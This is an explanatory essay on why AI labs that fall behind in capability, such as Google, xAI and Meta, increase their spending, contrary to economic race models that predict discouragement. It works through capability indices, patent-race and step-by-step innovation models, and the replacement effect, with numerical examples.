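# Why AI labs that fall behind often spend more, when economic race models predict they will slow down or quit

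## What it means to trail in the AI race

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known competitors are the American labs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The frontier is the capability of the strongest models at a given date. A trailing lab is one whose best model is clearly weaker than the frontier, and the gap is the difference in capability between them.

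Economists have modelled races between innovating firms for more than forty years, and many of their models predict that a firm that falls far enough behind will cut its effort or leave. The largest AI companies, at least, seem to have behaved differently. Google, xAI and Meta have each been well behind at some point since 2022, and each reacted by spending more.

### What a frontier lab buys

A lab trains a model by running an enormous amount of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in data centres with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The lab also needs data, some from the internet and some from paid experts, and researchers who can design a training run and notice when it is going wrong. Few people have done that at full scale,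 so labs bid against each other for them.

Computing is the cost with the best public data. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twenty times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. There is no comparable series for people and data, but individual deals give some idea of the prices. Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI work. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) lists both deals among the two companies' attempts to catch up.

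Most of these purchases outlast any one model. A lab that releases a disappointing model still has its data centres and most of its staff, and it can start another training run. The released model stays about as capable as it was at launch, while rivals keep releasing new ones. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 12 models from 7 October to 18 November 2026, and 44 over the year up to that point, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). A lab that releases nothing for a few months falls behind without making a mistake, and a lab with one very good release can catch up. The top place on the best-known capability index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

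### How to measure a gap

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. It exists because single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) become less useful as models improve. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and a harder one on which older models score close to zero doesn't help compare old models with new ones. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

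The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models get better. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI takes all the scores it has and estimates every C, D and α at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the scale. On the one with the shallow slope, a model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59%. On the steep one the same improvement takes it from 25% to 72%.

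Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that models could complete in tests by the evaluation group METR.

The scores are only a rough guide. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and some of the scores used in the index are self-reported, although Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects independent results. A model that excels at a narrow speciality may still score low. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, funded the research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some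 of its researchers worked on it, even though the index also scores Google's models. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product, and I know of no sign of bias in Google's favour.

A gap on this scale can be measured in points or by the time since the leader first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI scored Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, at 155.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, scored 157.7, which is 2.6 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both passed Muse Spark's score on 5 February, so the lag was at least two months. The two measures agree here, because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a 2.6-point rise takes a little over two months. But the 90% interval around Muse Spark's score runs from 151 to 164, so a gap of this size could be mostly noise.

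The gap in points and the gap in months do not always match. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI put their lag at four months. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of nearly seven months. The likely reason for the difference is that the frontier rises in jumps, so a follower can match a score the leader reached only four months ago when the leader has just moved well above it.

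The frontier also rises at a changing pace, and when it rises faster, the same gap in points amounts to fewer months. By late November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both stood at about 174, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in under sixteen months, or at least 18 points a year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, which gives a rough idea of what counts as a large gap.

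A lab's market position can differ from its position on the index. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the index that November, but Parekh put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Opinion about who is winning changes even faster. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI looked unstoppable, largely because ChatGPT had come first. Google was then seen as the leader, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

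Users' preferences give yet another ranking. On Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models held the first three places in the week of 16 November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, published that ranking and Arena's separate one for building web pages, where OpenAI had four models in the top ten and Meta had none. So whether Meta was trailing that week, and by how much, depends a good deal on what the models are asked to do.

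A lab can also be behind in models but ahead in the resources needed to build them. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranked five labs for 2026 on their models and on several inputs. Meta came last on models but second on data and third on computing power, while xAI came fourth on models and second on computing power. These rankings are one forecaster's judgements, but estimates of past training fit the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used over seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 (July 2025) as OpenAI used to train GPT-5 (August 2025), yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower, 147 against 150. xAI's large supply of chips did not put it in the lead, but it did give the company enough computing power to try again.

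### The discouragement prediction

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago uses two runners to illustrate the prediction that these labs seem to contradict. While the runners are side by side, both push hard because a little more effort may decide the race. If one pulls slightly ahead, both still have reason to push, one to extend the lead and the other to keep it from growing. But if the gap becomes very large, the runner behind sees no chance of winning and slows down or stops. The leader, with no close rival, may then ease off too.

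The prize in a race is the value a firm expects from winning. Another billion dollars of research buys a much smaller chance of that prize when the firm is ten steps behind than when it is one step behind. If the firm is far enough behind, the added chance is worth less than the billion dollars, so economic race models predict that the firm will slow down or quit (the discouragement prediction).

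The Institute was explaining a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*. They show that a fall in long-term interest rates can raise investment by market leaders more than investment by followers, leaving markets more concentrated. They also tested the model on company data going back to 1962 and found that leading firms gained more from falling rates, as it predicts. This is fairly indirect support for the part about runners, since a leader can gain from lower rates without any follower giving up. Other race models also predict that followers will slow down or quit, but for different reasons, and they disagree about how large the gap has to be.

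The prediction that trailing labs will slow down or quit depends heavily on what counts as "far enough behind." The race models measure a gap in technology steps, and no rule converts those steps into index points or months. A lab seven months behind might be too late to compete in one model and still a serious contender in another.

Three cases test the prediction, and the firms in them trailed in quite different ways:

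- Google, from late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Google was strong in research, and its own scientists had published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT rests, in 2017. What it lacked was a comparable product in the hands of the public.
- xAI, from 2023. Musk's company started from nothing, with no model, no data centre and no customers, in the year in which OpenAI released GPT-4.
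- Meta, from April 2025. Meta's Llama models had been among the leading open-weight models, and the disappointing release of Llama 4 cost it that position.

Race models predict how much effort a trailing lab will make, so a lab that spends more after falling behind contradicts them even if the extra spending achieves little. Meta and SpaceX had both come back within reach of the leaders by August 2026, although a fund manager who spoke to Axios would not say that they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

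The runners also differ from these companies in ways that could matter. A runner who drops out loses only the race, whereas Google had a search business that a rival's chatbot might damage. A lab can learn from what its rivals publish, but a runner cannot copy the leader's stride mid-race. Runners also decide how much of their own strength to spend, while a lab often spends other people's money, and a single founder may decide how much. This leaves open whether Google, xAI and Meta acted against the race models' predictions or faced conditions that the models leave out.

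## Why race models predict that a trailing firm slows down or quits

In most race models, a firm quits when continuing would cost more than its remaining chance of winning is worth. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision, and the firm may quit while it still has a fair chance of winning. The models differ in how this comparison changes as a firm falls further behind, and in some, a follower works harder than the leader.

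### How a tiny head start can end a race

The strongest version of the prediction comes from work on patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the other gets nothing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues set out conditions under which any head start, however small, makes the rival drop out at once. They called this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

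Two firms compete for a prize V. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on its experience, which is the total time it has spent on research, and the chance rises with experience. Research costs c per unit of time, and no firm can speed it up by paying more. If a firm with experience ω succeeds at the rate μ(ω), then while the race lasts it expects to earn, per unit of time,

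μ(ω)·V − c

A firm's net return from research is negative at the start, when the firm knows little, and positive later. Research is therefore an investment in which the firm accepts early losses to reach a better position.

The result also assumes that a firm racing alone would make money, but that two firms would both lose money if they both stayed in until the discovery. It further assumes that a firm cannot return once it stops, and that no firm can commit in advance to continuing whatever happens. A threat to stay in is therefore credible only if staying would still be profitable when the firm had to carry it out.

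Suppose the leader started one month before the follower. Economists reason backwards from late in the race, a method called backward induction. If both firms keep going, each will eventually have enough experience to expect to break even by staying to the end, even if its rival also stays. The leader reaches that point first, and from then on nothing the follower does can make it leave. The follower, still a month short of that point, would expect a loss if it stayed, so it quits.

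Earlier in the race, the follower can foresee that it will have to quit, and its small chance of making the discovery before then does not justify what it would spend. Its only hope is that the leader gives up first. But the leader can also foresee that the follower will quit, so it has no reason to give up, and the follower quits on the first day. The result is the same whether the head start is a month or a day.

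Oddly, the follower may have almost as good a chance of winning as the leader. Discovery is partly luck, and a firm with 23 months of experience could easily beat one with 24. But the follower cannot become the favourite, because a firm that starts a month behind stays a month behind. Fudenberg and colleagues call it leapfrogging when a firm overtakes a rival in experience, as opposed to getting lucky, and they trace ε-preemption to the fact that leapfrogging is impossible. They regarded the result as an extreme case. At the other extreme were older models in which past research has no effect on a firm's present chances, so no firm can ever be ahead and everyone competes until the discovery.

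### What keeps a follower in

Fudenberg and colleagues found two changes to the model that give a follower a reason to stay. One is to split the research into stages, such as a preliminary discovery followed by the development of a patentable product. A firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which makes it the favourite and may lead the rival to quit.

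An example with constant success rates shows where the follower's limit lies. Let the prize be 100 and the discount rate r be 10% a year. In the second stage a firm succeeds at a rate θ of 0.5 a year, so it needs two years on average, and it pays 10 a year for the research. A firm that is alone in the second stage can expect

(θV − 10) / (r + θ) = 40 / 0.6 = 66.7

If both firms are in the second stage, each can expect

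(θV − 10) / (r + 2θ) = 40 / 1.1 = 36.4

The second figure is lower because the rival may end the race at any moment.

Now suppose the leader has passed the first stage and the follower has not. Completing the first stage would only bring the follower level with the leader in the second stage, a position worth 36.4. The follower completes the first stage at a rate of 0.5 a year, so a year of first-stage research is worth 0.5 × 36.4 = 18.2 to it. If that research costs 15 a year, the follower continues, but if it costs 20, the follower quits as soon as the leader has passed the first stage.

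At a cost of 20, the decision is close. A follower that stayed would have an even chance of finishing the first stage before the leader finished the second, and then an even chance of winning from there, so it would win one time in four. Its expected winnings would be 25, a quarter of the prize of 100, and its research would also cost 25 on average. It would break even if money later were worth as much as money now, but the 10% discount rate turns this into a loss. A slightly larger prize of 110 would keep it in, because a year of first-stage research would then be worth 20.5, just above the cost.

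The same firm was right to enter the race. While both firms are in the first stage, finishing it first is worth 66.7, because the rival will then leave, and a year of research is worth 33.3. The value of that research changes only if the rival finishes the stage first.

A follower can also stay in the race if the leader doesn't see its moves right away. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay. In every period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A leader that takes single steps to save money risks finding that the follower has caught up. A follower two or more steps behind still quits, but one that is only one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps.

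Suppose the prize is 100, taking one step costs 5, and sprinting two steps costs 15. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower sprints while the leader takes a single step, they tie, and each wins half the time. If both sprint, the leader wins. Either firm would do worse if its choice were predictable, so in equilibrium the leader sprints 70% of the time and the follower quits 80% of the time. When the follower sprints, it has a 30% chance of a tie worth 50. That comes to 15, which only covers the cost of sprinting, so a firm one step behind gains nothing on average.

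A firm two steps behind gives up because sprinting could at best move it to one step behind, and that position has no value. A larger prize doesn't help, because the leader would respond by sprinting more often. In the two-stage example, a prize only 10% larger kept the follower in the race, so the two models differ on whether a larger prize can keep a firm that is well behind from quitting.

Shortening the delay shrinks the gap at which the follower gives up, and with no delay the model returns to ε-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues noted that a firm that is behind could still expect a profit if the discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough, so they did not press the point that a follower's position is worth nothing.

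### Catching up one step at a time

A patent race ends with the discovery, but AI labs sell their current models while they work on the next ones, and a lab that loses the lead can win it back. A later family of economic models comes closer to describing this competition. In these models, two firms invest to improve their technology, and their current profits depend on the gap between them. The follower has to match the leader's technology before it can overtake, which is called step-by-step innovation. Firms with equal technology are called neck-and-neck.

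These models turn on an equation for what a firm is worth at each gap. Let F(s) be the value of a firm that is s steps behind. Liu and colleagues, whose work on interest rates lies behind the story of the two runners, use an equation that amounts to this:

r·F(s) = π(s) − a·[F(s) − F(s+1)] + (e + κ)·[F(s−1) − F(s)] − c(e)

The left side is the yearly return an investor would want on the firm's value at the interest rate r. The term π(s) on the right is the firm's current profit. The leader moves another step ahead at the rate a, and each time the follower loses F(s) − F(s+1) in value. The follower moves a step closer at the rate e through its own research, and at the rate κ for free as some of the leader's knowledge spreads. The last term, c(e), is the cost of the research.

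The follower chooses only e, and the only gain from e is F(s−1) − F(s), the extra value of being one step closer. A follower slows down wherever getting one step closer adds little value, even if winning the race would be worth a great deal.

Liu and colleagues first solve a small version with only a few positions. A firm that gets two steps ahead has won for good and earns 1 a year for ever. A firm one step ahead also earns 1, level firms earn half each, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. An effort of e costs e²/2 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, their equations give these values:

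| Position | Value of the firm | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead, for good | 10.0 | none |
| One step ahead | 6.2 | 3.75 |
| Level | 2.5 | 3.79 |
| One step behind | 0.5 | 1.96 |
| Two steps behind, for good | 0 | none |

The follower puts in about half as much effort as the leader. Since costs rise with the square of effort, it spends a little over a quarter as much.

The reason is in the row for level firms. Two level firms would be worth 5 each if they shared the market peacefully, but they are worth only 2.5 because each spends so heavily on getting ahead of the other. The follower would have to go through that spending contest before it could lead, so drawing level adds only 2.0 to its value. The leader adds 3.75 by moving further away from the contest. According to Liu and colleagues, followers hold back because they expect the leader to fight harder as the gap narrows.

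In the full version the ladder has no top. Each unit of research costs the same up to a maximum, so firms generally invest either as much as they can or nothing. The follower invests when it is at most k steps behind and stops when the gap is larger. The leader keeps investing up to at least the same gap, to build a buffer, and stops when it is so far ahead that another step adds almost nothing. The free spread of knowledge can bring a follower that has stopped back within k steps, and it then starts investing again. When Liu and colleagues fitted a version in which each additional unit of research costs more than the last to American data on productivity and profits, the leader invested more than the follower at every gap.

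The cutoff k grows without limit as the interest rate falls towards zero, because a patient firm will keep going at a larger gap. A low rate therefore gives a trailing firm at a given gap a reason to keep going. Very low rates still favour leaders, which is their main finding, because leaders respond even more strongly than followers and gaps tend to grow beyond the point at which followers stop.

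All of this assumes that the follower cannot overtake the leader in a single step. Liu and colleagues show that the result of the small version still holds if the follower can sometimes overtake this way. They write that if followers could always do it, lower interest rates would always raise investment across the economy.

### Models in which the follower works harder

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) used nearly the same equation before Liu and colleagues did. The important difference is that in the earlier paper, a single success brings the follower level with the leader, however large the gap. The follower still can't overtake in one step, but a success gains it F(0) − F(s) instead of F(s−1) − F(s).

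That is enough to reverse the prediction. A firm's value falls as it drops further behind, so the gain from drawing level grows with the gap. Going by the table above, a firm two steps behind would gain roughly 0.5 from moving up one step and 2.5 from drawing level, although the values would change somewhat under the new rule. Aghion, Harris and colleagues find that when the steps are small and the two firms' products differ a little, the follower's effort is roughly proportional to the gap. A follower three steps behind does about three times as much research as the leader.

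The follower's effort also depends on how hard the firms compete once they are level. If customers see no difference between the two products, level firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The follower then gains almost nothing by drawing level, and if each step is small, its effort falls close to zero. With larger steps it still does some research, because it has to draw level before it can lead. Aghion, Harris and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which each extra step behind lowers the follower's chance of catching up. Followers did less research in that version than in the basic model, and leaders did more.

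Followers also stay active in a later model, from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). The gap between firms in this model can never exceed one step, because whenever the leader improves its technology, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous one. In any industry where one firm is ahead, the leader can't increase its lead, so it does no research and the follower does all of it.

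In this paper's model, tougher competition discourages the follower from innovating, and its distance behind the leader has no effect. When level firms compete harder, the follower gains less by drawing level, so it reduces its effort but does not quit. If followers can't copy for free and the interest rate is close to zero, the formula for the follower's effort gives a fall of about 20% between the weakest competition the model allows and the strongest. The abstract says that competition discourages laggard firms from innovating, and economists often take the paper as evidence that firms get discouraged when they fall behind.

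Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared the model with data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. Patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. More competitive industries also had a wider productivity gap between the best firm and the rest, as the model predicts. These are industry averages, so they don't show whether any particular trailing firm cut its research.

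Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found hard-working followers for a different reason. He was dissatisfied with earlier races in stages, in which the leader does more research than the follower because it is closer to the end and each success is worth more to it. In those models, research within a stage leaves nothing behind until the firm completes the stage. Doraszelski let knowledge build up, so that a firm's success rate is

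λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current research effort and z is the knowledge it has gathered so far. The weights λ and γ set how much each of them counts. The exponent ψ sets whether each addition to the stock of knowledge helps more than the last one or less.

A firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off because its past work keeps improving its chances. The follower has a smaller stock and can't ease off as much, so it may spend more than the leader. Doraszelski's equations have no exact solution in general, so he solved them by computer for five main cases. In each, the race lasts three years on average and the loser gets a fifth of the winner's prize. In the case where only current effort counted, both firms spent the same. In three of the cases with lasting knowledge, the follower always spent more than the leader. In the fifth case, each addition to the stock helped more than the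 last, and the follower spent less than the leader early in the race and more later.

Doraszelski had real races in mind, such as the one to sequence the human genome. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be first. The project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003, and Celera, which had started behind, completed a draft in 2000. Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, as evidence that firms sometimes try to catch up when they are behind, though a few selected cases can't show how often they do.

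In Doraszelski's model, a follower can outspend the leader and still be discouraged by the leader's progress. When only past effort counts, the follower spends more than the leader at every point, but it cuts its spending as the leader's knowledge grows. In some of his other cases, a follower with enough knowledge of its own spends more as the leader advances.

Whether a discouraged firm quits or only slows down depends largely on the model's cost assumptions. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, research has a fixed running cost, so a firm must pay all of it or leave. In the models of Aghion, Harris and colleagues and of Doraszelski, the first bit of research costs almost nothing, so a follower does at least a little whenever it has anything to gain. AI labs have both options. Training a frontier model has a high minimum cost, but a lab that stops paying it can still build smaller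 models.

### Which assumptions carry the result

No model needs every assumption below, but dropping one often weakens the prediction and sometimes reverses it.

- The follower has to close the gap one step at a time. This may be the most important assumption, since Aghion, Harris and colleagues get the opposite result by letting one success close the whole gap.
- The follower pays for most of those steps itself. The more it can learn from the leader for free (spillovers), the less each step costs.
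- The leader can see the follower coming and has time to respond.
- Firms that are level fight hard enough to use up much of what the follower would gain by catching up.
- Losing the race does no damage to the firm's existing business.
- Staying in has a substantial minimum cost. Without one, a follower may slow down but has no need to quit.
- The firm cares only about expected profit, whoever runs it and whoever pays.

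Some of these assumptions clearly do not fully hold for AI labs. Labs can keep a training run secret and usually announce a model when it is finished, so a leader may not see a challenger until late. Labs also learn a good deal from each other. It is less clear whether a lab that is well behind has to repeat each of the leader's steps or can catch up with one good training run.

### What would refute the prediction

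A trailing lab can increase its spending without refuting the prediction, because the models predict how much effort a firm will make for a given prize. In the two-stage example, a follower that quits at a prize of 100 stays in at 110. If everyone comes to believe that AI is worth twice as much, leaders and followers should both spend more, and some firms that would have quit will stay. If a lab doubles its spending while the leader triples its own, the lab's effort has fallen relative to the leader's, much as Liu and colleagues would expect.

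A fair test would check whether a firm far behind the leader still makes a high effort relative to the leader when the prize is held fixed. The gap has to be large because nearly all of these models predict a hard fight between close rivals. The test should also count new spending separately from the use of data centres that the lab already owns. Once a lab has paid for a data centre, continuing costs less, so it may sensibly stay in a race that it would not enter if it were starting now.

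If a trailing lab passed this test, that would be evidence against ε-preemption and the model of Liu and colleagues, but not against every race model. Aghion, Harris and colleagues predict that followers outwork the leader, and so does Doraszelski in most of his cases. The result would also suggest that a lab can close a large gap in a single step or that its past research keeps its value.

The hardest part of testing this prediction is holding the prize fixed, because nobody can observe what a company expects to win. Comparing the follower with the leader partly solves this, since a prize that grows for everyone should raise the leader's spending too. The comparison fails when the race is worth more to one firm than to the other, which may happen when one has a profitable older business to protect.

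## When losing the race would damage the existing business

In a basic patent race, a firm that quits earns nothing and has nothing further to lose. A company with an established business could still lose profits it already earns if a rival wins. This loss, which it would suffer whether or not it took part in the race, is called the losing penalty. Spending meant to protect existing profits is called defensive investment.

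Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a firm with more to lose will compete harder, because existing profits also give a firm a reason to leave things as they are.

### Why existing profits can discourage innovation

The argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm comes from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. As *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains, Arrow compared the two when either could invent a cheaper way to make the same product. The competitive firm earns little before the invention, so nearly all the profit from it is a gain, while the monopolist already earns a good profit and gains only the increase. Economists call this the replacement effect, because a monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profits.

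Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from an old product and would earn $12 billion with a new one. If nobody else can build the new product, it adds only $2 billion a year to the company's earnings. A newcomer with the same invention might earn $6 billion in competition with the old product. Arrow called an invention drastic if it is so good that the old product no longer limits what the inventor can charge. In that case, the newcomer earns the full $12 billion.

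### Why they can also encourage it

Arrow's monopolist is safe from competition whether it innovates or not. Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, an established monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent on a new technology, and the firm that spends more gets it for certain. If the newcomer wins and the invention is not drastic, the two firms share the market. Say the newcomer then earns $6 billion a year and the established firm earns $3 billion. If the established firm wins instead, it earns $12 billion. Winning is therefore worth $9 billion a year to the established firm and $6 billion to the newcomer, so the established firm will outbid the newcomer.

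| Yearly gain from having the new product | Old product keeps some customers | Old product becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm, if no rival can build it | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Established firm, if a rival otherwise will | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| Newcomer | $6 billion | $12 billion |

The established firm bids more because competition lowers the total profit in the market, here from $12 billion to $9 billion. Awaya and Krishna (2019) express this as an inequality in *Startups and Upstarts*. If a monopolist earns m and each of two equal competitors earns d, then m > 2d, so m − d > d. The monopolist therefore loses more when a rival enters (m − d) than the rival gains (d).

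This result depends on a patent that closes off the whole technology, and AI labs have no equivalent. If Google matches OpenAI, it still has to compete with Anthropic, Meta and others, so its spending can protect a share of the market at best. The model is also of little use for understanding how firms catch up. Fudenberg and colleagues group it with races in which any advantage, however small, is enough to drive out the rival. The monopolist's advantage is that it values the patent more than its rival does.

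A race model by Harris and Vickers, which Gilbert describes, comes closer to the position of a trailing firm. In this model, a firm that has done less research can still be the effective leader if it values the prize enough, and its rival then drops out. Having a large business to protect could therefore, in principle, make up for a technological gap.

### When each effect is stronger

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied to Gilbert and Newbery with a model in which spending more improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. The established firm invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. Gilbert attributes this to the replacement effect. The established firm keeps its old profits until somebody succeeds, and its own success would end them just as a rival's would.

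Gilbert adds that this conclusion is sure to hold only for drastic inventions. When the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, he finds plausible examples in which an established monopolist invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant.

The balance also depends on how soon the rival is likely to succeed. In the case where the old product keeps some customers, with a discount rate of 10% a year, having the new product today is worth $60 billion to the newcomer, or $6 billion a year for ever. To the established firm it is worth only $20 billion if no rival would ever build the product, but $90 billion if a rival is about to. The two firms' gains are equal when the rival would need seven and a half years on average. The established firm has more to gain than the newcomer if the expected wait is shorter than that, and less if it is longer. The release of ChatGPT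 could have changed Google's calculation in this way even if the search business was worth as much as the day before.

A firm that shares its market with many others has less monopoly profit to defend, and Gilbert cites work by Vickers in which a newcomer outbids such firms for a small improvement. He also cites Boone, who finds that the least efficient firm values a new process most when competition is weak, and the most efficient firm does when competition is fierce.

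The history of the disk-drive industry suggests that the replacement effect can be powerful. Awaya and Krishna recount that of the 17 firms in the business in 1976, only IBM's disk-drive division survived until 1995. Many firms failed to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in time, even though they had a great deal to lose. Igami, whom they cite, estimates that the replacement effect accounts for about 60% of the turnover.

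### The two-stage race with a penalty

The two-stage patent race model shows how large the penalty for losing must be to keep a follower from quitting. In one example, the prize V is 100, the discount rate r is 10%, the yearly success rates are μ = 0.5 in the first stage and θ = 0.5 in the second, and second-stage research costs 10 a year. With no penalty, a follower still in the first stage quits if its research costs 20 a year, because that research is worth only 18.2 a year.

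Now suppose the follower's old business loses L if the leader wins. If the follower quits, the leader will win sooner or later, and the expected loss is worth θL/(r+θ) today. If the follower reaches the second stage, it may win the prize or suffer the penalty, and its position is worth (θV − 10 − θL)/(r+2θ). The follower continues if

μ·[(θV − 10 − θL)/(r+2θ) + θL/(r+θ)] > yearly cost of first-stage research

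With a penalty of 40, the follower's position in the second stage is worth 18.2, down from 36.4. But quitting, which used to cost it nothing, now costs it 33.3. Reaching the second stage therefore leaves it 51.5 better off than quitting, and a year of first-stage research is worth half of that, or 25.8. This is more than the research cost of 20 at which the firm previously quit, so it now stays in the race.

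A much smaller penalty would have kept the follower in the race. It stays once L reaches about 9.6, less than a tenth of the prize. Raising the prize from 100 to 108 would have the same effect. The penalty has to be slightly larger than the increase in the prize because the firm receives the prize as soon as it wins, while the loss it avoids would have come later.

With a penalty of 40, the follower expects to lose 28.1 if it stays in the race and 33.3 if it quits. The research still costs about 1.7 more than the expected prize, but it reduces the expected damage to the old business from 33.3 to 26.4. A company that judged the project only by its own costs and revenue would shut it down and expect to lose more overall. The reduction in damage is modest because a follower that stays in the race still loses three times out of four.

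A threat to the old business keeps the follower in the race only if winning would prevent the damage. Suppose the new technology reduces the value of that business by 40 whoever wins. A year of first-stage research is then worth only 16.7, less than if the follower had no old business, because its own success would bring the loss sooner. This is the replacement effect, and it makes the follower quit. Google would face this problem if people took their questions to a chatbot with fewer advertisements than its search pages, because it would lose some search revenue even if it owned the chatbot.

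### What Pichai and Zuckerberg have said

In July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said that AI applies across Search, YouTube, other Google services and the cloud business, and that any surplus infrastructure would remain useful for a long time.

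Search was by far the largest of these businesses. Search and related advertising brought in $48.5 billion of Alphabet's $84.7 billion in revenue that quarter, while capital expenditure was $13 billion. Alphabet does not report search profit separately. If search earned the 40% operating margin of the wider Google Services division, it made about $19 billion in the quarter, or $78 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, permanently losing 25% of that annual profit would cost the company about $190 billion. An extra $19 billion of investment would then pay for itself if it made such a loss ten percentage points less likely.

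But Pichai told the analysts that AI was improving Search, not that Search was in danger, and he presented the cloud business as a chance to grow. His remark about surplus infrastructure is a separate argument for spending, since it concerns how much the company would lose if it built too much. In the two-stage race, a follower that could recover a tenth of its research costs would stay in even if losing carried no penalty, because its net cost would fall from 20 to 18.

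Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar comparison on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", as reported by Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*. If a company plans for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, in five years and it is possible in three, he said, the company would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history. Meta had recently said it would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, a figure that also covers its ordinary business operations there.

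Zuckerberg was describing a missed opportunity and did not name any existing business that would suffer. In a race model, that opportunity is already part of the prize, so adding a penalty for missing it would count the same money twice.

Meta does have a business that a rival's AI could damage. It makes its money from advertising in Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, which most people use on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. In 2021, Apple weakened Meta's advertising by making it harder for apps to track users. If people came to do most things through another company's AI assistant, Meta could depend on one more firm for access to its own users. This is a plausible reason for Meta to want a strong model of its own, but Zuckerberg did not give it in his remarks about misspending.

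In the same interview, Zuckerberg acknowledged that an AI bubble was "definitely a possibility" and that Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). Meta could still face a penalty for losing the race. In the two-stage race model, a penalty of a tenth of the prize kept the follower competing, and a company can lose that much without going bankrupt.

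### How much the penalty can explain

Both executives were defending spending that their companies had already begun. A chief executive who wanted to build the biggest data centres out of pride would also say that underinvesting was the greater risk, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had spent less. A more informative test is whether companies with more to protect spend more. Google and Meta fit that pattern, but xAI does not, because it had no profits to defend when it started. Some other motive must explain why it entered.

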